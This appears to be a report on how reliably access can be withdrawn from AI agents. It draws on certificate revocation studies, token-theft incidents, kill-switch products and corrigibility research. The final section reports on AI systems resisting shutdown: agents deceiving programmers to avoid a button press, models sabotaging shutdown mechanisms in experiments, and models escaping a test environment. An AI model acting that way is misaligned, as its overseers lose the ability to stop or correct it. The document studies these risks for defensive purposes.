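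*Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed*, by Zhang, Choffnes and colleagues, treats the Heartbleed flaw as a natural experiment. Outsiders usually can't tell when an owner should have revoked a certificate, but after Heartbleed the date was the same for everyone affected. Three weeks after the announcement, the owners of popular websites had replaced fewer than 27% of the vulnerable certificates and revoked fewer than 13%.

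Some owners did react quickly. Netcraft counted more than 80,000 revocations in the first week. But Dumitraș (2014), who co-wrote the study, wrote that many administrators seemed not to understand the danger of getting a new certificate without revoking the old one. The mistake is easy to make because the website works equally well either way.

### Certificates that outlive a change of owner

A certificate can also stay valid after its holder sells the domain name, as the company in the earlier example did, or lets it lapse.

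In *Zombies in Alternate Realities*, Thottungal Valapu, Jonker and Sommese (2026) collected 52.2 million certificates for newly registered domains between October 2025 and April 2026. They found 675,000 that had outlived the domain's registration and then expired or been revoked. Certificate authorities had revoked only 4.3% of these, and the median certificate stayed valid for 75 days after the registration ended.

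The researchers also report that eight in nine certificates are never revoked, but that figure covers only the roughly 33,000 that were still valid when somebody registered the domain again. Authorities revoked 11.6% of these, compared with 3.9% of the others. Across all 675,000 certificates, about 96% were never revoked. In 7,300 cases, a server was still presenting the old certificate after the new registration, for a median of 49 days.

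These rates probably don't apply to established businesses. About 40% of the certificates belonged to domains that disappeared within five days, which suggests that people had registered them in bulk or that registrars had removed them for abuse. Holders like these have little reason to request a revocation. The study also shows only that attackers could have used the old certificates, not that any did.

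Certificates at least expire, which limited the problem. The researchers compared them with Maven Central, a public library of Java software, which checks once that a publisher controls a domain and then lets the publisher use a name based on that domain indefinitely. About 15% of these names were based on domains whose registration had ended. Someone had published new software under 214 of those names after the domain was registered again. A sub-agent that updates packages automatically could install such software without anyone at the company noticing the change of owner.

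### Deadlines for certificate authorities

Certificate authorities have to revoke within fixed deadlines. Until 2018, the industry's rules gave them 24 hours for any of 15 reasons. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC006* relaxed this, because a one-day deadline could harm site owners who couldn't replace a certificate in time, even when there was no immediate threat. It set these limits:

| Deadline | Examples of reasons |
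|---|---|
| 24 hours | The owner requests it, someone has obtained the private key, or the authority can't rely on its check that the applicant controlled the domain |
| Five days | Someone has misused the certificate, its information is wrong, or the owner hasn't renewed the domain name |
| Seven days | The certificate is an intermediate, and its key is stolen or another listed problem arises |

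The five-day limit for an unrenewed domain applies only once the authority is "made aware" that the domain has lapsed. The rule doesn't require authorities to look for lapsed domains, and the former owner has little reason to report one. This probably helps explain why authorities revoked so few of the certificates in the 2026 study.

### DigiCert's missed deadline

In July 2024, DigiCert, one of the largest certificate authorities, had to revoke 83,267 certificates belonging to 6,807 customers because of a missing underscore.

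Before DigiCert issues a certificate, the customer must prove control of the domain, for instance by adding a random value to the domain's public records. In one version of this check, the value becomes part of a subdomain's name and must start with an underscore. Some services let any user create a subdomain but reserve names with an underscore for themselves. Without the underscore, an ordinary user might have passed the check for the service's domain.

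In *DigiCert*, the company's incident report, Rowley traced the fault to a redesign that began in 2019, after which one of the company's systems no longer added the underscore or checked for it. An unrelated update in June 2024 fixed the fault by accident. Another authority asked DigiCert about the check that month, and a researcher raised the issue in July. DigiCert's staff kept asking the researcher for the serial numbers of affected certificates. They also spot-checked certificates, but mostly ones issued after the accidental fix. A full code review began on 27 July and found the cause within a day.

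Events then moved quickly (all times are UTC):

- **29 July, 02:17.** DigiCert publishes a preliminary report and says it doesn't expect to miss the 24-hour deadline.
- **29 July, 22:36.** It has a list of the affected certificates and warns customers that it will revoke them within 24 hours.
- **30 July, 19:01.** A court orders it not to revoke one customer's certificates.
- **30 July, 19:52.** It postpones the revocations, with a final deadline of 3 August.
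- **3 August, about 19:30.** It finishes revoking all 83,267 certificates.

DigiCert's systems could have processed all the revocations in about an hour and a half, but the last one came about 117 hours after the warning.

Compiling the list had already taken 20 hours. The data was in one place, but only one team could search it, and that team wasn't readily available. DigiCert counted its 24 hours from when it had the list. Others in the public discussion argued that the clock should start when an authority learns of the problem. Even if it had started with the preliminary report, customers would have had less than four hours to act on the warning.

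### The restraining order

The customer that went to court, Alegeus Technologies, runs a payment platform for healthcare benefits. It asked for a temporary restraining order, a short-term ban that lasts until a court can consider a dispute properly. According to CA/Browser Forum's *Dealing with Temporary Restraining Orders* (2025), Alegeus argued that an outage would keep people from their healthcare accounts and expose the company to penalties and lawsuits, whereas a seven-day delay would do DigiCert no harm. It also pointed out that the error had been DigiCert's.

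Alegeus said in its court filing, quoted in *Health Industry Company Sues to Prevent Certificate Revocation* (2024), that it had to coordinate the change with hundreds of clients and that its contracts generally promised them much more than 24 hours' notice. The article called such promises "bonkers", because a stolen key could force any company to replace a certificate within hours. A reader replied that Alegeus had plainly requested its own certificates, and asked what risk there was in leaving them valid for a few more days.

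The reader's objection is reasonable for Alegeus's certificates, but DigiCert couldn't quickly tell which other certificates someone might have obtained improperly. The affected system hadn't even recorded whether a value had an underscore. Postponing revocation for the whole group therefore left any improperly obtained certificates valid.

The order covered only Alegeus, so it doesn't explain the whole delay. A separate report on the late revocation, *DigiCert* (Rowley, 2024), describes talks with browser makers and with customers that ran critical infrastructure and couldn't replace their certificates in time. DigiCert decided to allow exceptions, and then many other customers asked for one. It hadn't been recording customers' reasons because it had planned to refuse every request. Reviewing the requests overwhelmed its staff, so on 1 August it gave everyone until 3 August, except customers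 who had already finished.

Most of these customers probably didn't have exceptional circumstances. The reason they gave most often was a lack of time. Some hadn't seen the warning, and others thought the email was phishing. DigiCert mainly blamed the lack of automation, though some customers with automated renewal couldn't meet the deadline either.

The legal dispute ended without settling whether an authority can breach a contract by following the industry's rules. According to heise's *DigiCert*, Alegeus's lawyers told the court on 1 August that there was a preliminary agreement and that Alegeus would accept a seven-day postponement. The companies' main contract apparently didn't mention revocation, but DigiCert later confirmed that Alegeus had also accepted terms that allowed it. The court hadn't received all the contract documents, according to the CA/Browser Forum's slides.

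DigiCert's incentives also favoured delay. The court could have punished it for ignoring the order, and some critical services would have gone down if it had revoked everyone else's certificates on time. The Chrome Root Program said it couldn't grant exceptions to the rules, but that this delay alone wouldn't lead to enforcement. Repeated delays were riskier. A month earlier, Chrome had announced that it would stop trusting Entrust, another certificate authority, after a pattern of failures that included late revocations.

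### Planning for mass revocation

CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC-089* (2025) requires every certificate authority to have a plan for revoking a large share of its certificates at short notice. The plan must specify when to activate it, who does what and how to contact customers. Authorities must test it every year and learn from the results. Since 1 December 2025, they have also had to state in their published policies that they have a plan. Mozilla already required such plans. Twenty-nine authorities voted for the change, none voted against it and Entrust abstained.

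A tested plan might have saved DigiCert much of the 20 hours it spent on the list, and could have included a procedure for handling requests for more time. But the rule applies to authorities, and most of the delay came from customers who couldn't replace their certificates.

DigiCert's main remedy was to support ACME Renewal Information, a standard that lets a certificate authority tell a customer's renewal software to replace a certificate early. Participants in the public discussion objected that this wouldn't help customers without such software. They're right, although the move to 47-day certificates should push more of those customers to automate renewal.

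The plans don't prevent another restraining order either. The CA/Browser Forum's slides suggested requiring authorities to contest such orders, publishing the names of customers that seek them, and changing the authorities' contracts. One participant in the DigiCert discussion proposed revoking first and notifying customers afterwards. That would have left Alegeus no time to go to court, but it would also have caused the outages that customers feared.

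### The Salesloft Drift tokens

Companies can lose track of access tokens even more easily than certificates, because employees can often grant one by clicking "allow". An outside supplier may then store tokens from many companies, which a thief can steal in a single attack.

Drift is an AI chat agent sold by the sales software company Salesloft. Many companies connected it to Salesforce, where they keep customer records, and Drift stored the access and refresh tokens for these connections. An intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June 2025, The Record reported, and later stole tokens from Drift's cloud environment.

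From 8 August until at least 18 August, the intruder used the tokens to export large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce accounts, according to *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

On 20 August, 12 days after the first known misuse, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens. They could do this for every customer at once, so no customer had to find and revoke its own tokens.

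But this revocation missed some of the stolen tokens. Salesloft said at first that customers without a Salesforce connection weren't affected. On 28 August, Google's investigators reported that the intruder had also taken tokens for Drift Email and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google accounts. Google revoked those tokens and switched off the connection. They had remained usable for about a week after the first mass revocation because nobody had realised they needed revoking.

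The intruder had also searched the exported data for passwords and keys to other services, including AWS. Revoking Drift's tokens did not disable these, so each affected company had to search its own records for them and replace them one by one. Larsen and colleagues advised Drift's customers to assume that every token connected to Drift had been stolen, which is safer than waiting for proof about each one.

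### A tool that wasn't on the supplier list

Vercel, which hosts websites and applications for other companies, disclosed in April 2026 that an attacker had entered its internal systems through an AI tool that one of its employees used.

The tool came from a small company called Context.ai. Its *Security Update* says Vercel wasn't a customer, but at least one Vercel employee had signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Vercel's Google settings appear to have allowed this. A list of Vercel's suppliers would probably not have included the tool. Vercel could have found it only by checking which apps its employees had connected to their Google accounts.

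Trend Micro dates the start of the attack to about February 2026, when malware infected a computer at Context.ai. According to PebbleFlow, a software vendor that summarised Context.ai's disclosures, Context.ai noticed an intruder in its cloud environment in March, closed that environment and notified one customer. But the intruder had already copied users' tokens. By PebbleFlow's account, some of these remained compromised until 19 April, so the intruder had at least two and a half weeks to use them after being noticed. Closing the environment stopped the tool but didn't revoke its tokens, the same mistake as stopping an agent's process without revoking its credentials.

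Vercel (2026) says the attacker took over the employee's Google account, used it to get into the employee's Vercel account, and from there reached customers' environment variables. These are settings an application reads when it runs, and customers often store database passwords and access keys in them. The attacker could read the ones customers hadn't marked as "sensitive".

Vercel could secure its own accounts but couldn't change a customer's password for an outside database, so it told customers to replace every exposed secret. It also warned that deleting their Vercel project or account wouldn't be enough. A stolen database password still works after the project that used it is deleted.

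Vercel's first count was also too low, and a wider search found a small number of additional customers whose accounts the attacker had compromised. The tool had hundreds of users across many organisations, according to Help Net Security's *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool* (2026), so Vercel published the tool's identifier to let other organisations check whether their employees had connected it. Vercel closed the incident on 16 October, almost six months after disclosing it.

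### Who pays for a revocation

If revoking access causes an outage, it happens immediately and everybody knows who caused it. When DigiCert announced that it would revoke certificates, the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned in *DigiCert Certificate Revocations* (2024) that this might temporarily disrupt websites and other services. Leaving access in place usually causes no harm that day, and any later harm may fall on someone else.

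A simple calculation shows how this can lead to a bad decision. Let K be the cost of the outage to the company that decides, p the chance that someone misuses the access if it stays, and H the harm this would do. If the company would bear only a share s of that harm, then:

revoking is worth it overall if p × H > K

revoking is worth it for the company if s × p × H > K

Suppose revoking access would cause an outage that costs a company $10,000, and leaving it in place carries a 2% chance of misuse that would do $1 million of harm. The expected harm is $20,000, so the company should revoke access. But if the company would bear only a quarter of the harm, its own expected loss is $5,000, and it saves money by doing nothing.

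p is also very hard to estimate. After Heartbleed, most owners had no evidence of whether anyone had stolen their keys, and it's tempting to treat an unknown risk as a small one. An administrator who revokes in time may never find out whether doing so prevented any harm.

Deadlines and the threat of losing browsers' trust give certificate authorities more to lose by waiting. An operator of AI agents may face no such pressure, so it has more to gain from reducing K. Reducing K should be easier for the operator than it was for DigiCert's customers, who needed a working replacement before they could give up the old certificate. A company that stops a misbehaving coding agent can usually manage without it for a day.

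A company can cut off an agent without disrupting other systems only if the agent has its own credentials. If the company's release system uses the same repository token as the agent, revoking the token also stops releases, and an employee who spots a problem with the agent at night may wait until morning to ask for permission. The company can avoid this by giving the agent a separate token and deciding in advance who may revoke it without asking. It also needs a list of every grant, including those that employees made for themselves, because the person on duty can't revoke a token that nobody has recorded.

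## How reliably specific powers can be withdrawn from an agent

A company that has listed every credential its agent holds can estimate how long withdrawing each one would take. But much of the evidence about revocation comes from website certificates, and an agent's operator is in a different position from a browser maker.

### Where agents differ from certificates

The biggest difference is that an operator can often stop the agent itself. A thief with a stolen certificate runs their own server, so the only defence is for browsers to refuse the certificate. The software company can end the coding agent's loop, or block its requests to the language model, without help from the code host or the bank. The agent then takes no new actions, even if all its tokens still work.

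The operator also deals with far fewer verifiers. If a certificate's revocation reaches 99.9% of a billion browsers, a million will still accept the certificate, and nobody can check them one by one. An agent might use 20 services, so the operator can send each one a harmless test request and phone those that still accept the token. But all 20 must act. If each has an independent 99% chance of acting on time, the chance that they all do is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. A single failure can also do more harm, because the service that misses the revocation could be the bank, whereas a browser that misses it exposes one person.

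A misbehaving agent is often faulty, not trying to defeat revocation. It may have misread an instruction and begun deleting the wrong files. Langley's case against soft-fail depended on an attacker who could block the status check, which a faulty agent has no reason to do. But an operator shouldn't count on this. OpenAI disclosed an incident in which its models got out of a test environment and accessed Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, according to a Quartz report quoted in Slashdot's *Can CrowdStrike's New 'AI Kill Switch' Shut Down Rogue AI Agents?* (2026). Tokens can also be stolen, as the Drift tokens were. A certificate is useless without its private key, but many access tokens work for anyone who has a copy, so a thief can keep using a token after the agent is stopped.

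In other ways, the operator of an agent is worse off. Someone might visit their bank's website twice a week, so a browser that receives notice of a revocation a day late may not have encountered the certificate in the meantime. A coding agent, by contrast, uses its repository token all day. It can also use its credentials to obtain more for its sub-agents, whereas a bank can't use its website's certificate to issue certificates to others.

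The operator doesn't run most of the verifiers, so its position is more like a website owner's than a browser maker's. It can request a revocation but then has to wait for other organisations to act on it.

The certificate studies found stale copies, lost notices and checks that fail open, and all three can also occur when an agent's access is revoked. The percentages in those studies don't apply to agents, however. For example, Google's decision to leave most revocations out of Chrome's list can't be used to estimate how often a code host accepts a revoked token. An operator needs figures from the agent's own services to know how much these problems matter.

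### An estimate for the coding agent

The table below estimates how long each of the coding agent's powers would last after the company tried to withdraw it. The estimate is for planning and doesn't come from a test. It rests on these assumptions:

- The agent and its two sub-agents make one request a second between them. Model calls took 1.3 to 8.9 seconds in Deochake's tests, so three agents working in parallel could come close to this.
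- All those requests go to the one power in that row.
- The company starts the withdrawal as soon as it decides on it.
- Access tokens last an hour, and the agent renewed them just before the withdrawal.
- The company uses Google Cloud, and Microsoft's Exchange Online with continuous access evaluation.

| Power | Who enforces the withdrawal | Delay | Possible requests | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
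| Model access | The company's own gateway | 10 seconds (assumed) | 10 | Tool calls and scripts already running, and all the agent's tokens |
| Repository | The code host | One hour, if its servers only read the token (assumed) | 3,600 | Copies of the code, changes already made and builds already started |
| Cloud role | The cloud provider | Seven minutes or longer (documented) | 420 or more | Servers already running and the nightly job |
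| Mailbox | The mail provider | Up to 15 minutes (documented) | 900 | Sent email, and possibly scheduled email |
| Payments | The bank | Five minutes (assumed) | 300, within the monthly limit | Completed payments, and possibly pending ones |
| Sub-agents' access to the company's servers | The company's own gateway | 40 seconds with heartbeats (documented by Deochake) | 40 | Requests the servers have already accepted |
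| Code access that a sub-agent gave the testing service | The code host | One hour, if revocation doesn't reach derived tokens (assumed) | 3,600 | Any code the service has copied |

The company has the most control over model access and its own gateway, because it runs the verifier for both. Cloud and mail access should usually end within minutes, but Google gives no maximum. The repository figure is the least certain, because the agent may get only one or two requests through instead of 3,600 if the code host looks up every token. Asking the host how it checks tokens would improve the estimate more than refining any other row.

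For payments, the spending limit matters more than the number of requests the agent can make before the bank cuts it off. If the company allows the agent $2,000 a month and it has spent $500, it can spend at most another $1,500, whether the bank takes five minutes or five hours to withdraw its access. This holds only if the bank enforces the limit itself and counts pending payments. With the cloud role, a single request can start a hundred expensive servers, but the company can reduce that risk by limiting the number of servers too.

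The rows also affect each other. If all three agents reach their model through the company's gateway, they will make almost no new requests after the first 10 seconds, even though the repository token works for an hour. The 3,600 requests then matter only if something else can use the token, such as a script an agent has already started, or a thief. In an emergency, the company should usually block model access first and then revoke the tokens, except when a task would be dangerous to leave half finished, such as an update to a live server.

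The company can run drills in which it revokes a test credential and times how long each service keeps accepting it. It can then replace the assumed delays with these measurements.

A few successful drills aren't strong evidence of reliability, however. If a revocation fails 10% of the time, the chance of 30 successful drills in a row is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. So after 30 successes, the company could rule out failure rates above 10% with reasonable confidence, but not a rate of 5%. The company also wouldn't know how the service behaves during an outage unless one happened during a drill.

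### What products called kill switches do

Several companies now sell a "kill switch" for AI agents. The products act at different points, and some do less than their advertising suggests.

Okta sells software that manages logins for companies and, more recently, for their agents. Its kill switch for agents is manual. According to Okta's support page, an administrator has to disable the agent's record, the application linked to it and the authorization server that issues its tokens. The agent then can't get new tokens, but its existing ones keep working until they expire or the administrator revokes them.

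Disabling the authorization server may also affect other software. If the company's release system gets its tokens from the same server, releases will stop when its current token expires.

Okta's switch doesn't trigger automatically, even if the agent breaks a policy or behaves strangely. For a fast response, Okta advises customers to set up monitoring alerts and keep written instructions for whoever responds. Okta plans to add automatic triggers but hasn't released any, so the time someone takes to notice an alert and follow the instructions adds to the delay.

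Agents that reach their tools through Okta's Agent Gateway are easier to stop. Okta (2026) explains in a datasheet that the gateway holds the credentials, so the agent never handles them. When an administrator deactivates the agent, the gateway also blocks requests that use unexpired tokens, according to Okta's help pages. Requests that bypass the gateway would still get through.

Okta says in its product announcement that a feature called Universal Logout can "instantly revoke all access tokens" and end an agent's access across the whole company. This doesn't necessarily contradict the support page, which treats revoking existing tokens as a separate action from disabling the agent. But an administrator who has read only the announcement might disable the agent and assume that its tokens have stopped working. Even if the administrator revokes them, a service that never checks with Okta could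 keep accepting them.

Microsoft's guide to disabling agents also splits the job into separate policies. One blocks tokens for the agent's own identity, another blocks them for a user account the agent works through, and a third stops people from signing in to the agent. Microsoft recommends first running these policies in a mode that only reports what they would have blocked. This helps prevent accidental outages, but a company has to do it before an emergency.

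The security company CrowdStrike started with the agent's connection to its language model when it launched its AI Kill Switch on 3 November 2026. The switch is part of Falcon Guardian, a product for monitoring and controlling AI agents. According to EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026), it can block an agent's access to its models at CrowdStrike's own gateway or at another company's gateway connected to the agent. The model's provider can still serve other customers.

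If the software company used this switch on the coding agent, the agent's next request to its model would fail. A tool call already in progress could still finish, and the agent's repository token would stay valid. The switch also wouldn't affect an agent that reached its model without going through the gateway.

The switch isn't very selective yet. CrowdStrike's *Falcon Guardian* describes it as cutting off "designated AI models and providers" and lists enforcement by type of agent as "coming soon". So if the software company blocked the coding agent's model, it would probably also block every other agent using the same model through that gateway.

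CrowdStrike has advertised wider powers, claiming on its conference page that the switch lets defenders "terminate rogue agents at the root" (CrowdStrike, 2026). According to the press release quoted by Slashdot, a defender can end an agent where it runs, stop it from launching again and cut off its network access. But EconoTimes reported at the launch that CrowdStrike was still developing controls for agents' machines, identities and applications, and had given no date for when defenders would be able to end an agent on the machine where it runs. The summary of a blog post by CrowdStrike (2026) is more accurate, describing quick control over model access and a foundation for containing agents later.

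In comments that Slashdot reproduced from CSO Online, Apeksha Kaushik, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, compared a kill switch to an emergency brake, which might prevent further actions without reversing those already taken. She added that how well the switch works depends on how quickly someone detects the problem, which environments the switch covers, and whether an attacker has compromised the agent or the security system. An attacker who controls the gateway, for example, might be able to keep the agent connected to its model.

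Another product would be better suited to stopping one agent among many. JetStream Security says in *JetStream Releases ‘AI Kill Switch’ to Shut Down Individual Agents* that its switch halts a single compromised agent "in seconds" and leaves the others running. A buyer should test the company's claim with several agents that share a model and a gateway.

### Withdrawing a whole model

A model's provider can cut off every agent that uses the model. This happened in June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order, which arrived on 12 June, used export control powers to bar all foreign nationals from the models, including those living in the US and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The government hadn't published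 the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) noted, so Anthropic's description is the main source for its terms.

The government was concerned about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method had exposed only minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. The company complied anyway, and Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had disabled both models by late that Friday.

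The US order didn't demand a general shutdown, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) pointed out. But Anthropic had no way to apply a rule based on nationality at the time, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic 'abruptly disables' Fable 5 and Mythos 5 following US government order*. Anthropic therefore cut off all customers, including Americans whom the order didn't cover.

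An operator faces the same problem on a much smaller scale when two agents share a token. A verifier can withdraw access selectively only if it can tell which requests to refuse. This is another reason to give each agent its own credentials in advance.

Anthropic said it had deployed the model to "hundreds of millions of people", and it apologised to customers for the disruption. Customers had no notice but could switch to another model, since Claude Opus 4.8 and others remained available, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions in a letter dated 30 June, ending what Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) called an 18-day standoff. MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reported on 1 July that Anthropic would restore Fable gradually and that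 Mythos was cleared for US organisations.

Withdrawing the models took only hours, even though they had customers around the world, because those customers used them over the internet and didn't have copies. A provider can't do this with an open-weight model, which people can download and run on their own machines.

Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) says powerful AI systems can't be shut down from a single point because they run across many computers. Axios was discussing rogue AI that acts outside human control and might be running on computers its developer can't reach. Its claim is therefore consistent with what happened in June, when Anthropic withdrew a commercial service that it still controlled.

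Withdrawing a model does not revoke the credentials that customers have given their agents, either. If the coding agent had been running on Fable, the company could have switched it to Opus that evening, and the agent could have kept using the same repository token, cloud role and mailbox. That helps a company that wants to keep working, but a company that no longer trusts an agent's instructions or software has to revoke the credentials as well, because a new model could repeat the same mistakes.

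Removing one power usually causes much less disruption than stopping the model. This affects how much evidence an operator needs before acting. Suppose misuse of the payment permission would cost the company $100,000. Removing that permission for a day would cost it $100 in delayed purchases, while stopping all its agents would cost $5,000. Ignoring harm to others, each option is worthwhile if the chance of misuse is greater than its cost divided by the harm:

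remove the payment permission if p > 100 ÷ 100,000 = 0.1%

stop all the agents if p > 5,000 ÷ 100,000 = 5%

With these invented figures, the company can justify removing the payment permission on a suspicion 50 times weaker than it would need to stop the agent completely. This assumes that both options prevent the harm equally well, which may not be true. An agent without the payment permission might still get a payment made by emailing a colleague to ask for it. If the company knows which power the agent is misusing and can see that its other work is normal, removing that power is the better choice. If nobody understands what the agent is doing, it is safer to stop it completely and investigate.

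### Legal requirements for a stop function

EU law will soon require some AI systems to have a stop function. Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses people's credit. Where appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing such a system must be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state".

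Reaching a safe state can require more than switching off the model. If an agent stops halfway through changing a patient record, the incomplete record may be dangerous. The provider might have to let the agent finish the change or restore the old version before it stops. Either option takes time, which can conflict with stopping as quickly as possible, and Article 14 sets no time limit.

Article 14 doesn't mention credentials either, and its wording leaves room for two readings of when a system has halted. Suppose a system has scheduled 500 rejection emails to job applicants, and a mail provider sends them an hour after someone presses the stop button. The system's provider could argue that the system halted when its model and loop stopped, but the person who pressed the button would reasonably say that it hadn't worked. The second, stricter reading fits the article's purpose better, since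 human oversight is supposed to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

The coding agent probably isn't a high-risk system, because writing software for a small company isn't among the uses the Act lists. If the company used an agent to rank job applicants, Article 14 would probably apply. The provider would have to build the system so that people can oversee it, and a separate article would require the company to assign competent people to do so.

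These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices.

*Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) describes three bills that members of the US Congress introduced between July and September 2026. The AI Kill Switch Act would make developers slow down, suspend or shut down systems that risk catastrophic damage. Like the June order, it would act on the model and could leave its customers' credentials valid. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop standards and guidelines for controlling AI agents. Republican congressman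 Tom Kean Jr. introduced the third bill, the AI Emergency Button Act. The Stop Rogue AI Act seems the most likely of the three to help with revocation, because standards for agents could specify how quickly outside services must refuse a withdrawn credential and how they should confirm that they have done so.

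## Partial revocability as a form of corrigibility

Products and laws meant to make AI agents stoppable mostly act on the systems around an agent. Researchers who study corrigibility, which is whether an AI system accepts correction, have mostly focused on the agent itself. They often assume that a stop command works once somebody gives it, but the evidence on revocation gives good reason to doubt that.

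### Why an agent might resist

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) introduced the idea. A corrigible agent, as the paper describes it, at least tolerates its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off, and doesn't deceive or manipulate them. If a safety measure such as a shutdown button breaks, the agent tends to repair it, or at least reports the fault. When it creates new agents, it preserves the programmers' ability to shut it down.

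An agent with almost any goal has a reason to resist being shut down, because it will usually achieve more of that goal if it keeps running. Soares and colleagues studied this with a small model in which the agent acts, the programmers decide whether to press a shutdown button, and the agent acts again. The agent scores points for its task if nobody presses the button, and for shutting down if somebody does.

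Suppose the task is worth 100 points to the agent, shutting down is worth 40, and there is a 50% chance that the programmers press the shutdown button. The agent expects 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 40 = 70 points. If it gave up 10 points of task value to deceive the programmers, and this cut the chance of a press to 10%, it would expect 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 40 = 85 points. The agent therefore expects to score higher by deceiving them.

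Raising the reward for shutting down to 160 points creates the opposite problem. The agent could give up 10 points to make a button press more likely, perhaps by behaving badly on purpose. If that raised the chance to 90%, it would expect 153 points instead of 130. With a reward of exactly 100 points, neither trick is worth the points the agent gives up. But an agent that gets the same reward whether or not anyone presses the button has little reason to keep the button working. Soares and colleagues found no proposal that met all their requirements.

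*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that is designed to benefit a person but is uncertain what she wants. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while she decides whether to switch it off. Suppose the action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 points to her and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 points on average. Waiting is worth 6, because she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad. The robot therefore has a reason not to disable the switch.

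This works only if the person makes reasonably good decisions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

An operator who keeps interrupting an agent that learns from rewards by trial and error may teach it to avoid interruptions, for example by disabling its stop button. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) proved that some learning methods don't have this problem. One is Q-learning, which values an action by the best step that could follow it, whatever the agent actually does next. Sarsa, which learns from the step the agent actually takes, needs a small change to avoid it.

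### A stop command that always works

In Soares and colleagues' model, the button "causes the agent to stop operating". In the off-switch game, the outcome is worth zero whenever the person presses the switch, so pressing it prevents all of the harm. Orseau and Armstrong describe an operator who presses a "big red button" and leads the agent into a safer situation.

These simplifications are reasonable in work on an agent's incentives. Soares and colleagues said they didn't expect to attach literal buttons to real agents. They also called it unrealistic to assume, as their model does, that programmers can already specify a safe shutdown.

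Changing one number in the off-switch game shows what happens without a reliable switch. Let f be the chance that the switch fails when the person presses it. The value of waiting is then:

0.6 × 10 − f × 0.4 × 10

If the switch fails half the time, waiting is worth 4 points. That is still more than the 2 points for acting at once, so the robot remains willing to let her decide. But she is 2 points worse off than she would be with a working switch, and the robot's willingness to wait doesn't make up for that loss.

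Later work has relaxed some of the assumptions. According to *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), Carey and Everitt added in 2023 that the agent should keep people informed enough to know when to request a shutdown, and that the shutdown shouldn't cause harm. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) replaces the button with a more general request and lets the right response depend on the circumstances. A request is closer to what a real agent's operator can send. But the request goes to the agent, and the bank will keep honouring the agent's token until the issuer tells the bank it has been revoked.

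### The argument for including infrastructure

The connection between corrigibility and revocation rests on two premises:

1. To correct an agent by withdrawing a power, an operator needs the withdrawal to take effect.
2. Whether it takes effect depends on the verifiers as well as on the agent's motives.

An agent may therefore be hard to correct even when it accepts correction, and an operator can still limit an agent that doesn't. The first premise covers only corrections that take authority away from the agent. An operator can also correct an agent by giving it better instructions or retraining its model, and neither requires any action by a verifier.

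The coding agent could easily be willing to stop but still be hard to correct. Even if it stops as soon as the company tells it to, the testing service can still read the company's code and the mail provider will still send the scheduled email, so the company hasn't fully withdrawn the authority it gave the agent.

For agents unwilling to shut down, *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) separates the model from the program that runs it. A model asked to send an email only produces a request, which the program carries out. The same is true when the model tries to avoid being shut down. Anyone who controls the program, its credentials or its connections can therefore limit what the model does, whatever it outputs.

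Perez also summarises experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task. They did this even after being explicitly told to allow the shutdown. Those tests put the mechanism within the model's reach, and resistance seems to be much rarer in ordinary work. Perez cites a benchmark of realistic, harmless scenarios in which the rate was about 16%. That is still too high for an operator to rely on instructions alone. A check on the bank's own servers is much harder for an agent to sabotage.

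Deochake's heartbeat mechanism similarly limits sub-agents that are unwilling to shut down. But it doesn't detect misalignment, so somebody still has to notice the problem and stop the parent agent.

The second premise also raises the question of who controls the verifiers. Perez argues that the developer, the company deploying the agent and the infrastructure provider can each stop part of an agentic system, but none can stop all of it. To see how often anyone stops a harmful AI system, Perez had two language models classify about 1,400 reported incidents. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 kept for analysis, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible in principle, the technical means were mostly missing for agentic systems, while in cases such as deepfakes and fraud, mostly nobody had clear authority to act. The incidents cover many kinds of AI, and often nobody tried to stop the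 system, so the 80% doesn't measure how often attempts to stop an agent fail.

### How far the word stretches

Calling revocability "infrastructure-level corrigibility" is an interpretation that applies the term to the combination of the model, its program, its credentials and the services that check them. Soares and colleagues used "corrigible" for a type of reasoning, and *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) still defines corrigibility by the agent's willingness to shut down and its incentives around the shutdown button.

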